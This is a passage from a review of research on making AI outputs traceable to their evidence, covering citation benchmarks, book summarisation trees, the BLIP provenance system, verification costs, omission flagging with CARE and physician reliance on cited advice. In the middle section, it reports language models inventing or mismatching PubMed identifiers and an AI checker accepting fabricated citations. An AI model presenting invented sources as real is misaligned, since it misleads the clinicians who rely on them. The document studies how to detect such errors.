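In MAPLE, 11% to 17% of claims had no cited sentence that implied them. Some of these claims may be false, but a true claim can also fail this test. The model may cite the wrong sentence, as with the 240 adults. The claim may also combine two sentences, while MAPLE checks each cited sentence separately. If one sentence reports 120 patients on the drug and another reports 120 on the placebo, neither alone implies a total of 240. Or the model may add a fact it learned in training, such as that nivolumab is an antibody. A reader could confirm that in a textbook, but not by following the summary's links.

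Conversely, a claim can have good support but be missing from the reference summary. For GPT-5.2, the reference implied only 61.0% of the claims, but the model's own citations supported 85.6%. At least 24% of its claims were therefore supported by the abstract but missing from the reference. Judging a summary only by its agreement with a reference would count these claims as errors.

Even with a correct citation, a reader can still have to search through a long sentence for one number. MAPLE therefore also has models mark the exact phrases that support each summary. This was harder than citing sentences, with F1 scores between 66.1% and 84.5%. Even the best model missed about a fifth of the phrases the human annotator had marked. Correctly marked phrases contained 53% to 71% fewer words than the sentences around them. That should make summaries faster to check, although Chu and colleagues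 didn't time any readers.

### Citing from memory

The models in both benchmarks had the source text in their input. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to cite from memory. They used 36 scenarios about nerve and muscle diseases that doctors can easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. They then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for every paper identifier the models gave.

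Without a request for citations, none of the four models tested gave a relevant identifier. Ahmed and colleagues then told three models to cite a specific identifier for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most relevant citations, but most of its 577 identifiers led to the wrong kind of paper:

| What the identifier led to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A paper on neuromuscular disease | 88 | 15.3% |
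| A paper in an unrelated field | 455 | 78.9% |
| No paper | 34 | 5.9% |

The other two models did worse, with 11.8% and 10.4% relevant. Even these figures are generous, because Ahmed and colleagues counted any paper on neuromuscular disease as relevant, whether or not it supported the claim.

PubMed's identifiers are plain numbers, and most plausible numbers belong to some paper. A doctor who checked only whether the papers existed would have accepted 94% of Opus's citations. The model must have memorized some of the identifiers, since random numbers would lead to neuromuscular papers far less than 15% of the time. Asking another language model to check the citations didn't help, because it had no access to PubMed and rated fabricated citations as valid.

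A system that retrieves sources first can avoid invented identifiers, because the model only has to copy them from its input. Ahmed and colleagues built one that stores facts from PubMed papers and medical guidelines in a graph, each with its identifier. All 203 identifiers it cited were real and belonged to the right field, but only 37% of its claims had a citation. Ahmed and colleagues argue that doctors can also trace the uncited claims, because the system saves all the facts it gave the model. Those facts came from an average of 199 papers per scenario, so a doctor would have to search through them to find the source of an uncited claim.

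The citations also supported the claims less well than the headline result suggests. In a sample of 200 cited claims, the cited paper's abstract implied the claim in 53% of cases and contradicted it in 1%. In the remaining 46%, the abstract was on the topic but did not state the claim. Ahmed and colleagues count these cases as agreement when they report 99% agreement. GPT-4.1 both wrote the claims and judged this sample.

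They conclude that traceability needs a graph, because a version given the same kind of material as ordinary text produced no verifiable citations. But the passages given to that version had no PubMed identifiers, so the model had none to copy. In MAPLE, numbering the sentences was enough to make the summary traceable.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, built a retrieval system for Chinese diabetes guidelines. It stores each fact with a link to its guideline passage and a quality score that influences whether the system retrieves the fact. The system gave almost no invalid citations, but its evidence-grounded precision was 81.6%. Retrieval seems to prevent citations to nonexistent sources more fully than it prevents unsupported statements.

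### Summaries of summaries

A summary of a long book is hard to check, even with citations, because each statement may condense many pages. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, published in 2021 by Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to summarise a book in stages. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections of the book, then summarised groups of those summaries, until only one was left. The summaries form a tree, so a reader who doubts a statement at the top can find the lower summary it came from and continue down to the original text.

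*TreeReader* (2025) summarises each section of an academic paper from the summaries of its subsections, and readers can hover over the end of a key point to see its source. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) applies the method to findings from many studies. Experts sort the findings into categories, then a model summarises the narrowest categories and works upwards.

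Every stage can introduce errors. Suppose a book has 100,000 words and each summary turns 1,000 words into 100. The first stage produces 100 summaries, the second produces 10, and the third produces one. If each stage gets a claim right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that a claim at the top is right is

$$
0.95^3 \approx 0.857 .
$$

For a top summary with ten such claims, the chance that all of them are right is only $0.857^{10} \approx 0.21$.

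The final summary can also omit important facts. If each of the three stages keeps such a fact 80% of the time, only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of them reach the final summary. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, but real errors are not. A fact that the book repeats in several chapters has more chances to survive, and one misunderstanding of the plot can affect several claims.

Tracing one claim to the original text takes little reading: in this example, 1,000 words at each of three levels, or 3% of the book's length. A reader who stops before the original text may miss an error. If the first-stage summary included an event that isn't in the book and the later summaries repeated it accurately, the upper two links would both pass an entailment check. Some statements, such as one about how a character changes over the whole story, also can't be traced down a single path.

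*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that 95% of faithfulness errors in summaries of book-length texts were content that did not come from the source, while the other 5% misrepresented something in the source. If a summary misnames a murderer, a reader can find the murder in the book and correct the name. But an invented murder has no source passage, so the reader may have to search the whole book to be sure it isn't there.

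Entailment checks can also compare the levels of a summary with one another. *SciZoom* (2026) uses them on four versions of scientific papers, from a full text of about 12,000 words to a 20-word summary. Checking whether the long version implies the short one reveals additions but can't reveal omissions. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) can measure both kinds of change. It derives questions from the source, arranges them from general to detailed, and tests whether they have the same answers in another version.

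### From a recommendation to a claim to a publication

*Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) presents SCEPTER, which condenses hundreds of papers into a few recommendations for a psychologist. The psychologist describes a client, and a language model proposes three hypotheses, for example that caffeine is making a student's anxiety worse. SCEPTER searches PubMed for each hypothesis and ranks the results. The model then extracts single claims from the abstracts, and each claim keeps the identifier of its paper. If SCEPTER merges two nearly identical claims, it keeps both identifiers.

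SCEPTER scores each claim for its relevance to the client, the quality of the study, and the amount of research on the hypothesis. It drops a claim if another one is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The model writes recommendations from the claims that remain, and SCEPTER discards any recommendation that it can't trace back through a claim to a paper. Over 150 cases from a university counselling service, the average numbers were:

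| Stage | Average number |
|---|---|
| Papers found | 576 |
| Papers kept | 53 |
| Claims extracted | 69 |
| Claims selected | 7 |
| Recommendations | 3 |

Each claim has a recorded link to its paper, because the model had the abstract in its input when it extracted the claim. The abstract still may not support the claim, and Bâra and Oprea report no test of whether it does. The model could also recommend more than a claim justifies. Five psychologists rated the adequacy of the evidence 4.9 out of 5 on average, but such ratings can't replace comparing each claim with its abstract.

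The chain also doesn't lead to the papers SCEPTER filtered out. In one case, Bâra and Oprea raised the minimum relevance score for a paper from 0.15 to 0.30. The number of selected claims fell from 9 to 2, while the number of contradictions SCEPTER found between claims rose from 1 to 8. A psychologist could follow every link without realising how much the evidence on the screen depended on this setting.

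### Finding a passage that reproduces the answer

Entailment checks compare two texts, so they can't show whether a passage was enough for the model to reach its answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, test this directly with a system called BLIP. One example comes from a project in which journalists extract officers' names from police use-of-force records. A single record can have 35 pages, and the project has more than 1.5 million.

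Let $L(T, Q)$ be the model's answer to question $Q$ when it reads the full text $T$. BLIP looks for a set of sentences $P$ from that text for which

$$
L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q),
$$

where $\equiv$ means that the two answers are identical or have the same meaning. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any one sentence changes the answer. Trying every possible set would take $2^n$ runs for $n$ sentences. Removing one sentence at a time from the full text is more practical, but it took over two hours for documents of about 9,000 tokens.

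BLIP speeds up the search by first discarding most of the text. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer. It gives the model the best block, then the best two, and so on until the model produces its original answer again. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search.

BLIP then removes sentences from the remaining text in growing batches, starting from the end. Suppose 20 sentences remain and only sentence 5 matters. BLIP removes sentence 20, then 18 and 19, then 14 to 17, then 6 to 13. The next batch includes sentence 5, so removing it changes the answer. BLIP puts that batch back and returns to testing one sentence at a time. It repeats the process until it can't remove anything else.

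On five sets of documents, the final passages contained 3% to 11% of the text. The search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. Lin and colleagues also asked three models to list the sentences behind their answers, and those sentences reproduced the answer only 53% to 74% of the time. BLIP's passages always did because, by design, it keeps only passages that reproduce the answer.

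The link between the answer and the passage is an estimate. The passage is enough to reproduce the answer, but the model may have relied on a different passage when it read the full text. In one example, the question is when a paper was published, and the reference list contains another paper from the same year, so an entry about the wrong paper can reproduce the right answer. BLIP can search for several different passages, but a person has to decide which of them support the answer. If the model already knew the answer from training, BLIP could in principle remove every sentence, which would at least show that the answer didn't depend on the document.

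Averages are a problem here, as they are in databases, because a passage containing only the number 3 can reproduce the average of the numbers 1 to 5. A passage can also reproduce a wrong answer. Reading the passage may expose the mistake, but BLIP only tests whether the answer stays the same.

Eight people tried BLIP on questions about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. For comparison, they saw passages that a search program had retrieved, and answers without any passage. On average, they rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages at 4.75 out of 5 and the retrieved ones at 3.1. They said BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the retrieved ones. When they had no passage, they typically tried about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches.

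Passages that were sufficient for the model sometimes gave people too little information or included text they didn't need. One BLIP passage named a reporting officer under the heading "Use of force details", but participants couldn't tell whether that officer had used force. Another included a sentence mentioning Amazon, which the model needed to answer a question about the company's workforce, but participants already knew which company it was. Participants suggested highlighting the words that match each part of the answer, and Lin and colleagues propose controls to expand or shorten the passage. The study measured only how useful people found the passages, so it can't show whether BLIP helps them notice wrong answers.

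## How much evidence to show

BLIP's passages sometimes gave people too much or too little text, and designers of every kind of trace face the same problem. If a screen shows all the evidence, the one record that matters can be hard to find, but a selection may leave out evidence against the judgement. Layers ease the problem by keeping the hidden evidence a click away, though readers still have to decide which levels to open.

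### When opening a level pays

Every level has a verification cost, which is the time and effort a user needs to check an output against its evidence. Opening the level pays if

$$
p \times d \times H > c .
$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the item is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the reader notices the error after opening the level, $H$ is the harm that noticing it prevents, and $c$ is the verification cost. $H$ and $c$ must be measured in the same unit, such as money or minutes of work.

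Suppose an AI summary of a patient's chart makes 40 statements, and checking one against its source takes 12 seconds. Checking them all takes 8 minutes. If 2% of the statements are wrong, the average summary contains 0.8 errors, and a reader who notices three quarters of them catches 0.6, which works out to about 13 minutes of checking per error caught. A full check is therefore worthwhile if catching the average error is worth more than about 13 minutes of the reader's time, which is likely in a hospital but less likely for meeting notes.

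Errors are rarely spread evenly, though. Suppose that five of the 40 statements give drug doses and that 10% of those are wrong, so the doses account for 0.5 of the 0.8 expected errors:

| Statements opened | Time | Errors caught on average | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 doses | 60 s | 0.375 | 160 s |
| The other 35 | 420 s | 0.225 | 1,867 s |
| All 40 | 480 s | 0.6 | 800 s |

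A reader who checks only the doses catches more than half of the errors that a full check would, in an eighth of the time.

Many people already check selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of the language-model users surveyed said they always verify the output, 11% said they never do, and 51% said it depends on the situation. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would have a large impact, or when the answer seemed illogical or was outside their knowledge.

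The rule is hard to apply because a reader has to estimate $p$ before opening the level, and the reason to open it is to find out whether the item is wrong. Designers can help by testing which kinds of statement tend to be wrong and marking those. The rule also doesn't account for the risk that a reader will mistakenly change something that was right.

### Making checks cheaper

In many experiments, explanations have failed to reduce over-reliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that those explanations didn't make the AI's answers any easier to check. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a photographed meal takes about as much effort as estimating the calories of the whole meal.

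A study tested this idea on 731 people with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance on 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes, but reduced it on 50-by-50 mazes, which are hard to solve alone. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, as the rule would predict for a larger $H$. In one exploratory version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.

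Mazes are unusually easy to check. An unbroken route proves that the exit is right, whereas a medical summary can cite a correct source for every statement and still leave out something important. The software can turn the route blue only if it detects the AI's mistake, and a real system that could do that could simply correct the mistake. The experiments are good evidence for reducing the effort of checking, but other tasks may not allow such a large reduction.

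In a more recent experiment with a task closer to ordinary work, people judged factual claims with an AI prediction, an explanation and two evidence documents (*Show me the evidence*, 2026). According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same experiment, 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants found the evidence useful more often than any other information. Checking it took little effort because each claim had only two documents.

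Participants still used the AI's prediction in 36% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 73% where it was right. Opening the evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice an error, so $d$ can be well below 1 even for willing readers. However, some participants said that when an explanation didn't match the documents, the mismatch helped them see where the AI's reasoning had gone wrong.

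### When more detail hides an error

Extra detail takes longer to read and can make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but some also saw how the model calculated its prediction, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom.

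One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. Participants who could see the model's calculation corrected this error less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, found the same result. On ordinary apartments, where following the model more closely would have helped, seeing a simple version of the calculation didn't make people do so.

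Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In another experiment, they added a short note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. Participants who saw the calculation also did better when they had estimated all the prices themselves before learning about the model. This supports Gu and colleagues' proposal that pathologists should briefly assess a slide before they see any AI results.

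The harmful effect appeared on one invented apartment. On a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups' estimates were about equally close to the model's price. And the participants saw a global explanation of the model, not the evidence for a single finding. Still, one sentence about an unusual case helped more than a full view of the model.

### Progressive disclosure

A common answer to information overload is progressive disclosure, starting with a simple view and revealing more when the user asks for it. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) recommends this after testing the E-meter, a program that rates how positive a piece of writing is by adding up the weights of individual words from a list of 600. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, and another also coloured each word according to its weight.

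Before using the program, people expected the coloured version to be more accurate. After writing with both versions, the 74 participants split evenly over which they would choose again. Some found the colours distracting. Hiding the lower level led about a quarter of those who preferred the gauge to imagine a better program that considered the whole text instead of single words, but both versions used the same model.

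Showing the lower level caused misunderstandings too. In a second study with twelve students, some objected that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although research associates frequent use of "I" with low mood. Others could see the green and red words but not the rule for combining them. They counted the words and expected the majority to decide the rating, but one strongly negative word such as "angry" can outweigh several mildly positive ones.

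Springer and Whittaker propose revealing the explanation in stages. The first click would give one sentence about how the program works, the next would show the few words that mattered most, and further clicks would reveal the remaining words and details of the training data. They didn't test this sequence. They also suggest that a simple first view can help users by hiding small errors while they learn how the program works. Hiding errors may make a mood gauge more pleasant to use, but it is bad in a system whose errors users are supposed to catch.

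Tests from 2025 and 2026 are mostly favourable, but they rely heavily on users' opinions of the interface. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) describes interfaces that reveal a model's reasoning one step at a time. Among people who used a version with a graph, 97% rated the step-by-step reveal neutral or positive, which would include anyone who was indifferent to it.

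*DiLLS* (2026) presents layered summaries for people investigating why a team of AI agents failed. Users start with an overview of the agents' actions and can open each action to see its individual operations. The study's twelve participants reported a lower mental load with *DiLLS* than with the comparison interface. Nine of them benefited from labels in the overview that marked each action as completed, failed or not started. Unlike a bare list of levels, such labels give readers a rough idea of $p$ before they open anything.

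### What to open by default

If readers won't open everything, designers have to decide what appears without a click. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which presents an automatic citation checker, suggests that publishers with too many citations to check should start with those that support central conclusions, numbers, choices of method, or claims with serious practical consequences. With one of its classifiers, the checker costs about 1.1 cents per citation, so a publisher could also run it on every citation and have people review only those it marks as major errors, but then nobody would see the errors it misses.

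An item also deserves attention if it could change the overall judgement. For example, when xPath's mitotic count is close to a threshold, a doubtful cell can change the judgement.

Some levels contain too many items to show at once, so the choice of sample affects what a reader can learn. Suppose two of the 40 statements in the earlier summary are wrong and the screen has room to show sources for only ten. The ten that the model is most confident about would probably make the summary look better than it is. Ten random ones would give a fair impression, but they have only a 44% chance of including at least one of the errors. If the model's confidence is informative, the ten it is least confident about are the best choice for finding errors, but they make the system look worse than it is. Readers need to know how the sample was chosen and how many items they haven't seen.

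A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 20 random image patches from a long list are all correct, the list's error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Each piece of evidence also needs some surrounding context, which xPath's nested boxes supply and some of BLIP's passages lacked. Asking users how much detail they like may not determine how much to include, since the people who judged MExGen's explanations had no clear preference.

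### Simplified reasoning traces

When the evidence is a chain of reasoning, showing only a sample of the steps would leave gaps in the argument. Consensus, a logic program that detects events such as illegal fishing, produces full proofs that are useful to the engineers who maintain it but too complicated for most other users. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) shorten these proofs by removing one kind of information at a time.

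Their software turns a proof into a graph with four kinds of content: facts that a person entered, background knowledge, logical rules, and conclusions that the program drew along the way. It then applies up to three simplifying rules in a fixed order, and each one produces a shorter explanation. One of them removes routine logic, such as the step that joins two facts with "and". If $\mathcal{G}'$ is the shortened graph and $c$ is the conclusion, the shortening has to preserve

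$$
\mathcal{G}' \models c ,
$$

which means that the conclusion still follows from what remains. Blom and colleagues count on readers to supply the common knowledge that the software removed.

The explanations were tested with 123 online participants and five experts. People generally preferred the more detailed versions, but with routine logic left out. Opinions on background knowledge varied, and the experts didn't need it. This suggests that levels of explanation should differ in the kind of information they contain, as well as in length. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello et al., 2025) similarly proposes separate levels for technical specialists, expert users and the general public, but supports the idea with example cases instead of a user study.

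Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction, which doesn't show whether readers would notice a false conclusion. Suppose Consensus reports illegal fishing because its map of a country's waters is out of date. The map is background knowledge, so an expert who prefers the shorter explanation without it wouldn't see the error.

### Less trust but no more editing

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed evidence changes what people do. In each of two tasks, 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA had about 20 minutes to improve a roughly 300-word text that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They could also ask a chatbot about the papers.

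For one task, participants used an ordinary interface, in which clicking on part of the chatbot's answer brought up the source passage. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits each answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence from the papers. It also shows red cards for relevant claims the answer left out and a bar for the share of relevant claims it covered.

| Average result | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
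|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Share of the draft left unchanged, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface, but they didn't edit its text more. People who trusted the model more also kept more of its text when they used the ordinary interface (a correlation of 0.57), but this relationship disappeared with PaperTrail.

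The interface was probably part of the reason. One participant called it "cluttered" on a small laptop, and its nested windows could show only a line or two. More than half the participants mentioned the time limit. The chatbot took about 90 seconds to answer a question, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded some people because delays kept them from using the system properly.

The evidence was also inconvenient to reach, because PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers and not the draft that participants had to improve. To check a sentence in the draft, they usually had to ask the chatbot about it, wait, and then check the answer. At 90 seconds each, checking 40 statements would take an hour, compared with 8 minutes in the earlier example. The question bank was faster because its answers were prepared in advance, but it covered only questions that the researchers had anticipated.

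The study also measured how much participants edited, not how well. A participant who corrected a wrong number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. So participants could have corrected more errors even though they didn't rewrite more of the text.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues recommend adapting the amount of evidence to the question. The software might show a plain source link for a simple question and open the full list of claims for a complicated or controversial one. They have not tested this, and the software would have to recognise which questions are complicated.

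### Omissions

PaperTrail's red cards address omissions. Better links and faster clicks can't solve this problem because no link leads to an omission, so $d$ is zero no matter how many levels the reader opens, as with the three grading errors in the xPath study.

People are also bad at noticing gaps in reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found this in an experiment where people read flawed chains of reasoning from a model. They may have missed the gaps because they filled in unstated steps without realising it. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer.

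Missing information was the most common complaint about content when ten physicians tried a summarisation tool built into their hospital's record system. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed their written comments on 147 summaries. The physicians praised the summaries 71 times and reported missing information 46 times, confusing information 20 times and false information 5 times.

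One summary described a severe narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate". A physician could catch that error by comparing the statement with the note behind it. Another summary left out a patient's tests for a kidney transplant, which were mentioned in one of the source notes, and no statement in the summary would have led a reader to them.

These numbers count comments, so they are not error rates. The physicians may well have overlooked some omissions, which would make 46 too low. The tool also used an old model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and could process only 8,192 tokens at a time, which sometimes limited a summary to two notes. Current models can read far more, so this cause of omissions matters less now. But a larger limit wouldn't have helped with the transplant, because the tool had already read the note.

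Kahl and colleagues suspect that the tool's single fixed prompt caused some of the omissions. Emergency physicians and family doctors need different information from the same chart, so a summary can be complete for one and have a serious gap for the other.

PaperTrail can reveal some omissions because it extracts claims from the papers separately from the answer. But on two test collections, it found only 62% and 88% of the reference claims. Any claim it misses will not appear on a red card, so an answer can seem more complete than it is.

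### Flagging what a summary left out

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents software that also starts from the source and statistically controls how many omissions it misses. A language model rates how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it. CARE repeats each rating five times and averages the results into two scores between 0 and 1, one for importance and one for being missing from the summary. It flags a sentence if the first score is at least $\tau$ and the second is at least $\gamma$.

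In one example, the source is a conversation between a doctor and a patient with heart failure, and the thresholds are $\tau = 0.15$ and $\gamma = 0.05$:

| Part of the conversation | Importance | Missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient says hello | 0.00 | 1.00 | No flag |
| The doctor describes the examination | 1.00 | 0.00 | No flag |
| The doctor notes that there are no vision problems | 0.50 | 1.00 | Flag, a real omission |
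| The patient describes struggling to breathe at tennis | 1.00 | 0.50 | Flag, a false alarm |

CARE flagged six of the 38 turns in this conversation, including both real omissions. A second part of the software flags summary sentences that the source doesn't support.

The guarantee comes from the way CARE chooses $\tau$ and $\gamma$. A stronger model, GPT-5, first labels the real omissions in a set of calibration documents, using a summary written by a person as a guide to what matters. If $O$ is the set of real omissions in a document and $F$ is the set of flagged sentences, the loss is the share of omissions without a flag:

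$$
L = \frac{|O \setminus F|}{|O|} .
$$

If a summary has four omissions and CARE flags three of them, the loss is 0.25. A document without omissions has a loss of 0.

CARE begins with thresholds that flag nearly everything and moves towards stricter ones in an order that its designers fixed in advance. For each pair, it tests whether the data rule out an average loss above 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails the test, then picks whichever of the earlier pairs produced the fewest flags. The result is

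$$
\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[L] \le 0.15\big) \ge 0.95 ,
$$

where the probability refers to the choice of calibration documents. In other words, a hospital that calibrates CARE in this way has at least a 95% chance of getting thresholds that miss no more than 15% of the omissions in an average document. This takes at least 19 calibration documents. Even if CARE missed nothing in $n$ documents, the test's p-value could not fall below $0.85^n$, which first drops under 0.05 when $n$ is 19.

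CARE has to test both thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added the second one, the average loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%. When they calibrated both together, it was between 2.0% and 10.4% on five collections of documents.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound to a clinician reading one patient's summary. Because it covers only the average, between 56% and 94% of long documents still had at least one unflagged omission. It also gives a missing allergy the same weight as a missing minor detail. It holds only if new documents resemble the calibration documents, so a hospital can't simply adopt another hospital's thresholds.

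The measured loss also depends on what GPT-5 labels as important. On a small set of consultations, the loss was 6.7% using one clinician's labels and 21.0% using another's. Finally, CARE searches only the text it receives, so it would miss anything in a scanned letter that nobody had converted to text.

Reading the flagged sentences can take a long time. CARE flagged 26% of the source sentences in radiology reports and 29% in consultations, but 62% to 72% in three collections of longer documents. For one hospital's discharge summaries, that was an average of 236 out of about 359 sentences. At eight seconds per sentence, roughly the pace of the clinicians who tested CARE, reading the flagged sentences would take 31 minutes, compared with 48 minutes for the whole record.

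### Three clinicians try the flags

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE's flags in 75 reviews by three clinicians. Each clinician read source documents and AI summaries, highlighted important content that was missing, and edited the summaries. The researchers randomly assigned 37 reviews to include the flags and 38 to have none.

| Average per review | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
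| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The increase from 50.4% to 79.0% is statistically significant, but it includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights are a better measure of what they noticed. All three highlighted a larger share of the omissions when shown the flags, but the overall increase of 9.9 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

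According to GPT-5's labels, about one flag in six marked a real omission. At eight seconds per sentence, a reader would spend about 45 seconds for each omission found, which seems reasonable if the omission matters. The clinicians' highlights matched the labels slightly less often than the flags did, so part of the disagreement may be about what belongs in a summary.

The flags covered only 56.7% of the omissions in this study, while the guarantee requires 85% on average. Bedi and colleagues used an earlier version of CARE, so the study doesn't test the thresholds they now recommend. The three clinicians were also coauthors of the paper. Based on GPT-5's relabelling of 70 of the edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without the flags.

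## What happened when clinicians were given traceable evidence

An experiment to test whether traceable evidence helps clinicians would give three groups the same AI output, such as a tumour grade. The first group would see only the grade, the second would also see all the evidence for it on a single page, and the third would see the grade with that evidence arranged in levels they could open. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the evidence, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of drilling down. A fourth group, working without AI, would show whether the output was useful at all.

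The researchers would measure accuracy and time, and log which levels people opened. They would also include many wrong outputs, because an accurate system makes few errors for clinicians to catch. Clinician studies so far seem to have run only parts of this experiment. The xPath study, for example, compared the whole system with a viewer that had no AI.

### Right and wrong advice with citations

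In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how physicians respond to right and wrong advice. They built CORA, which answers multiple-choice questions about skin disease. One language model searches guidelines and a textbook, then searches up to twice more if it judges the results insufficient. Another model, Llama-4 Scout, reads the ten best passages, picks an answer and lists the passages it used. These are cited links, and they go only one level below the answer.

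The study's 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and all but three had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 questions. For every question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own. This produced 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
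|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Accuracy improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one. Some of the gain may come from physicians thinking about the question a second time, since none of them got a second attempt without CORA.

An average can hide new errors, so Chanda and colleagues also calculated two reliance rates:

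$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{relative AI reliance} &= \frac{\text{times the physician switched to CORA's answer}}{\text{times the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right}},\\[4pt]
\text{relative self-reliance} &= \frac{\text{times the physician kept their own answer}}{\text{times the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who copied every answer would have an AI reliance of 100% and a self-reliance of 0%. The actual rates were 64.3% and 64.6%, so these physicians did not follow CORA blindly. But both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

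| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This was over-reliance, even though they had just read and judged the evidence.

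It was still reasonable for the physicians to give the citations some weight. Among the cases in this table, CORA was right 121 times and wrong 23 times when a citation seemed supportive, or about 5 to 1. When no citation seemed supportive, it was right 50 times and wrong 25 times, or 2 to 1. But a passage can cover the right disease and drug without settling the question. Chanda and colleagues say that physicians did not reliably notice the difference, and call the result "grounding miscalibration". They add that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, which assumes that the textbook and the exam's answer key never disagree.

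Physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring CORA than by trusting it. They rejected 61 of its correct answers and replaced 17 of their own correct answers with its wrong ones. They changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones in total, so the other six changes must have happened when CORA was right, which the paper does not explain. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so copying every answer would have been more accurate than the physicians' final answers, which were right 82.6% of the time. Copying would still be a poor policy for a clinic, because someone has to catch CORA's errors.

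The self-reliance figures are imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. The gap is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

The study also can't show that the citations caused the gap, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomise which answers seemed supported. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. A hard question could also make physicians unsure of their own answer and make a wrong citation look plausible. No group saw CORA's answers without citations. To separate these explanations, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the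 topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all.

Conditions in a clinic would probably be harder. The questions came from the 45.5% of a question bank for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, and Chanda and colleagues left out questions with more than five cited passages. Highlighting also made the relevant sentences easy to find. The ratings were compulsory, so the study did not measure how often physicians would read citations by choice.

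### The same advice with and without an explanation

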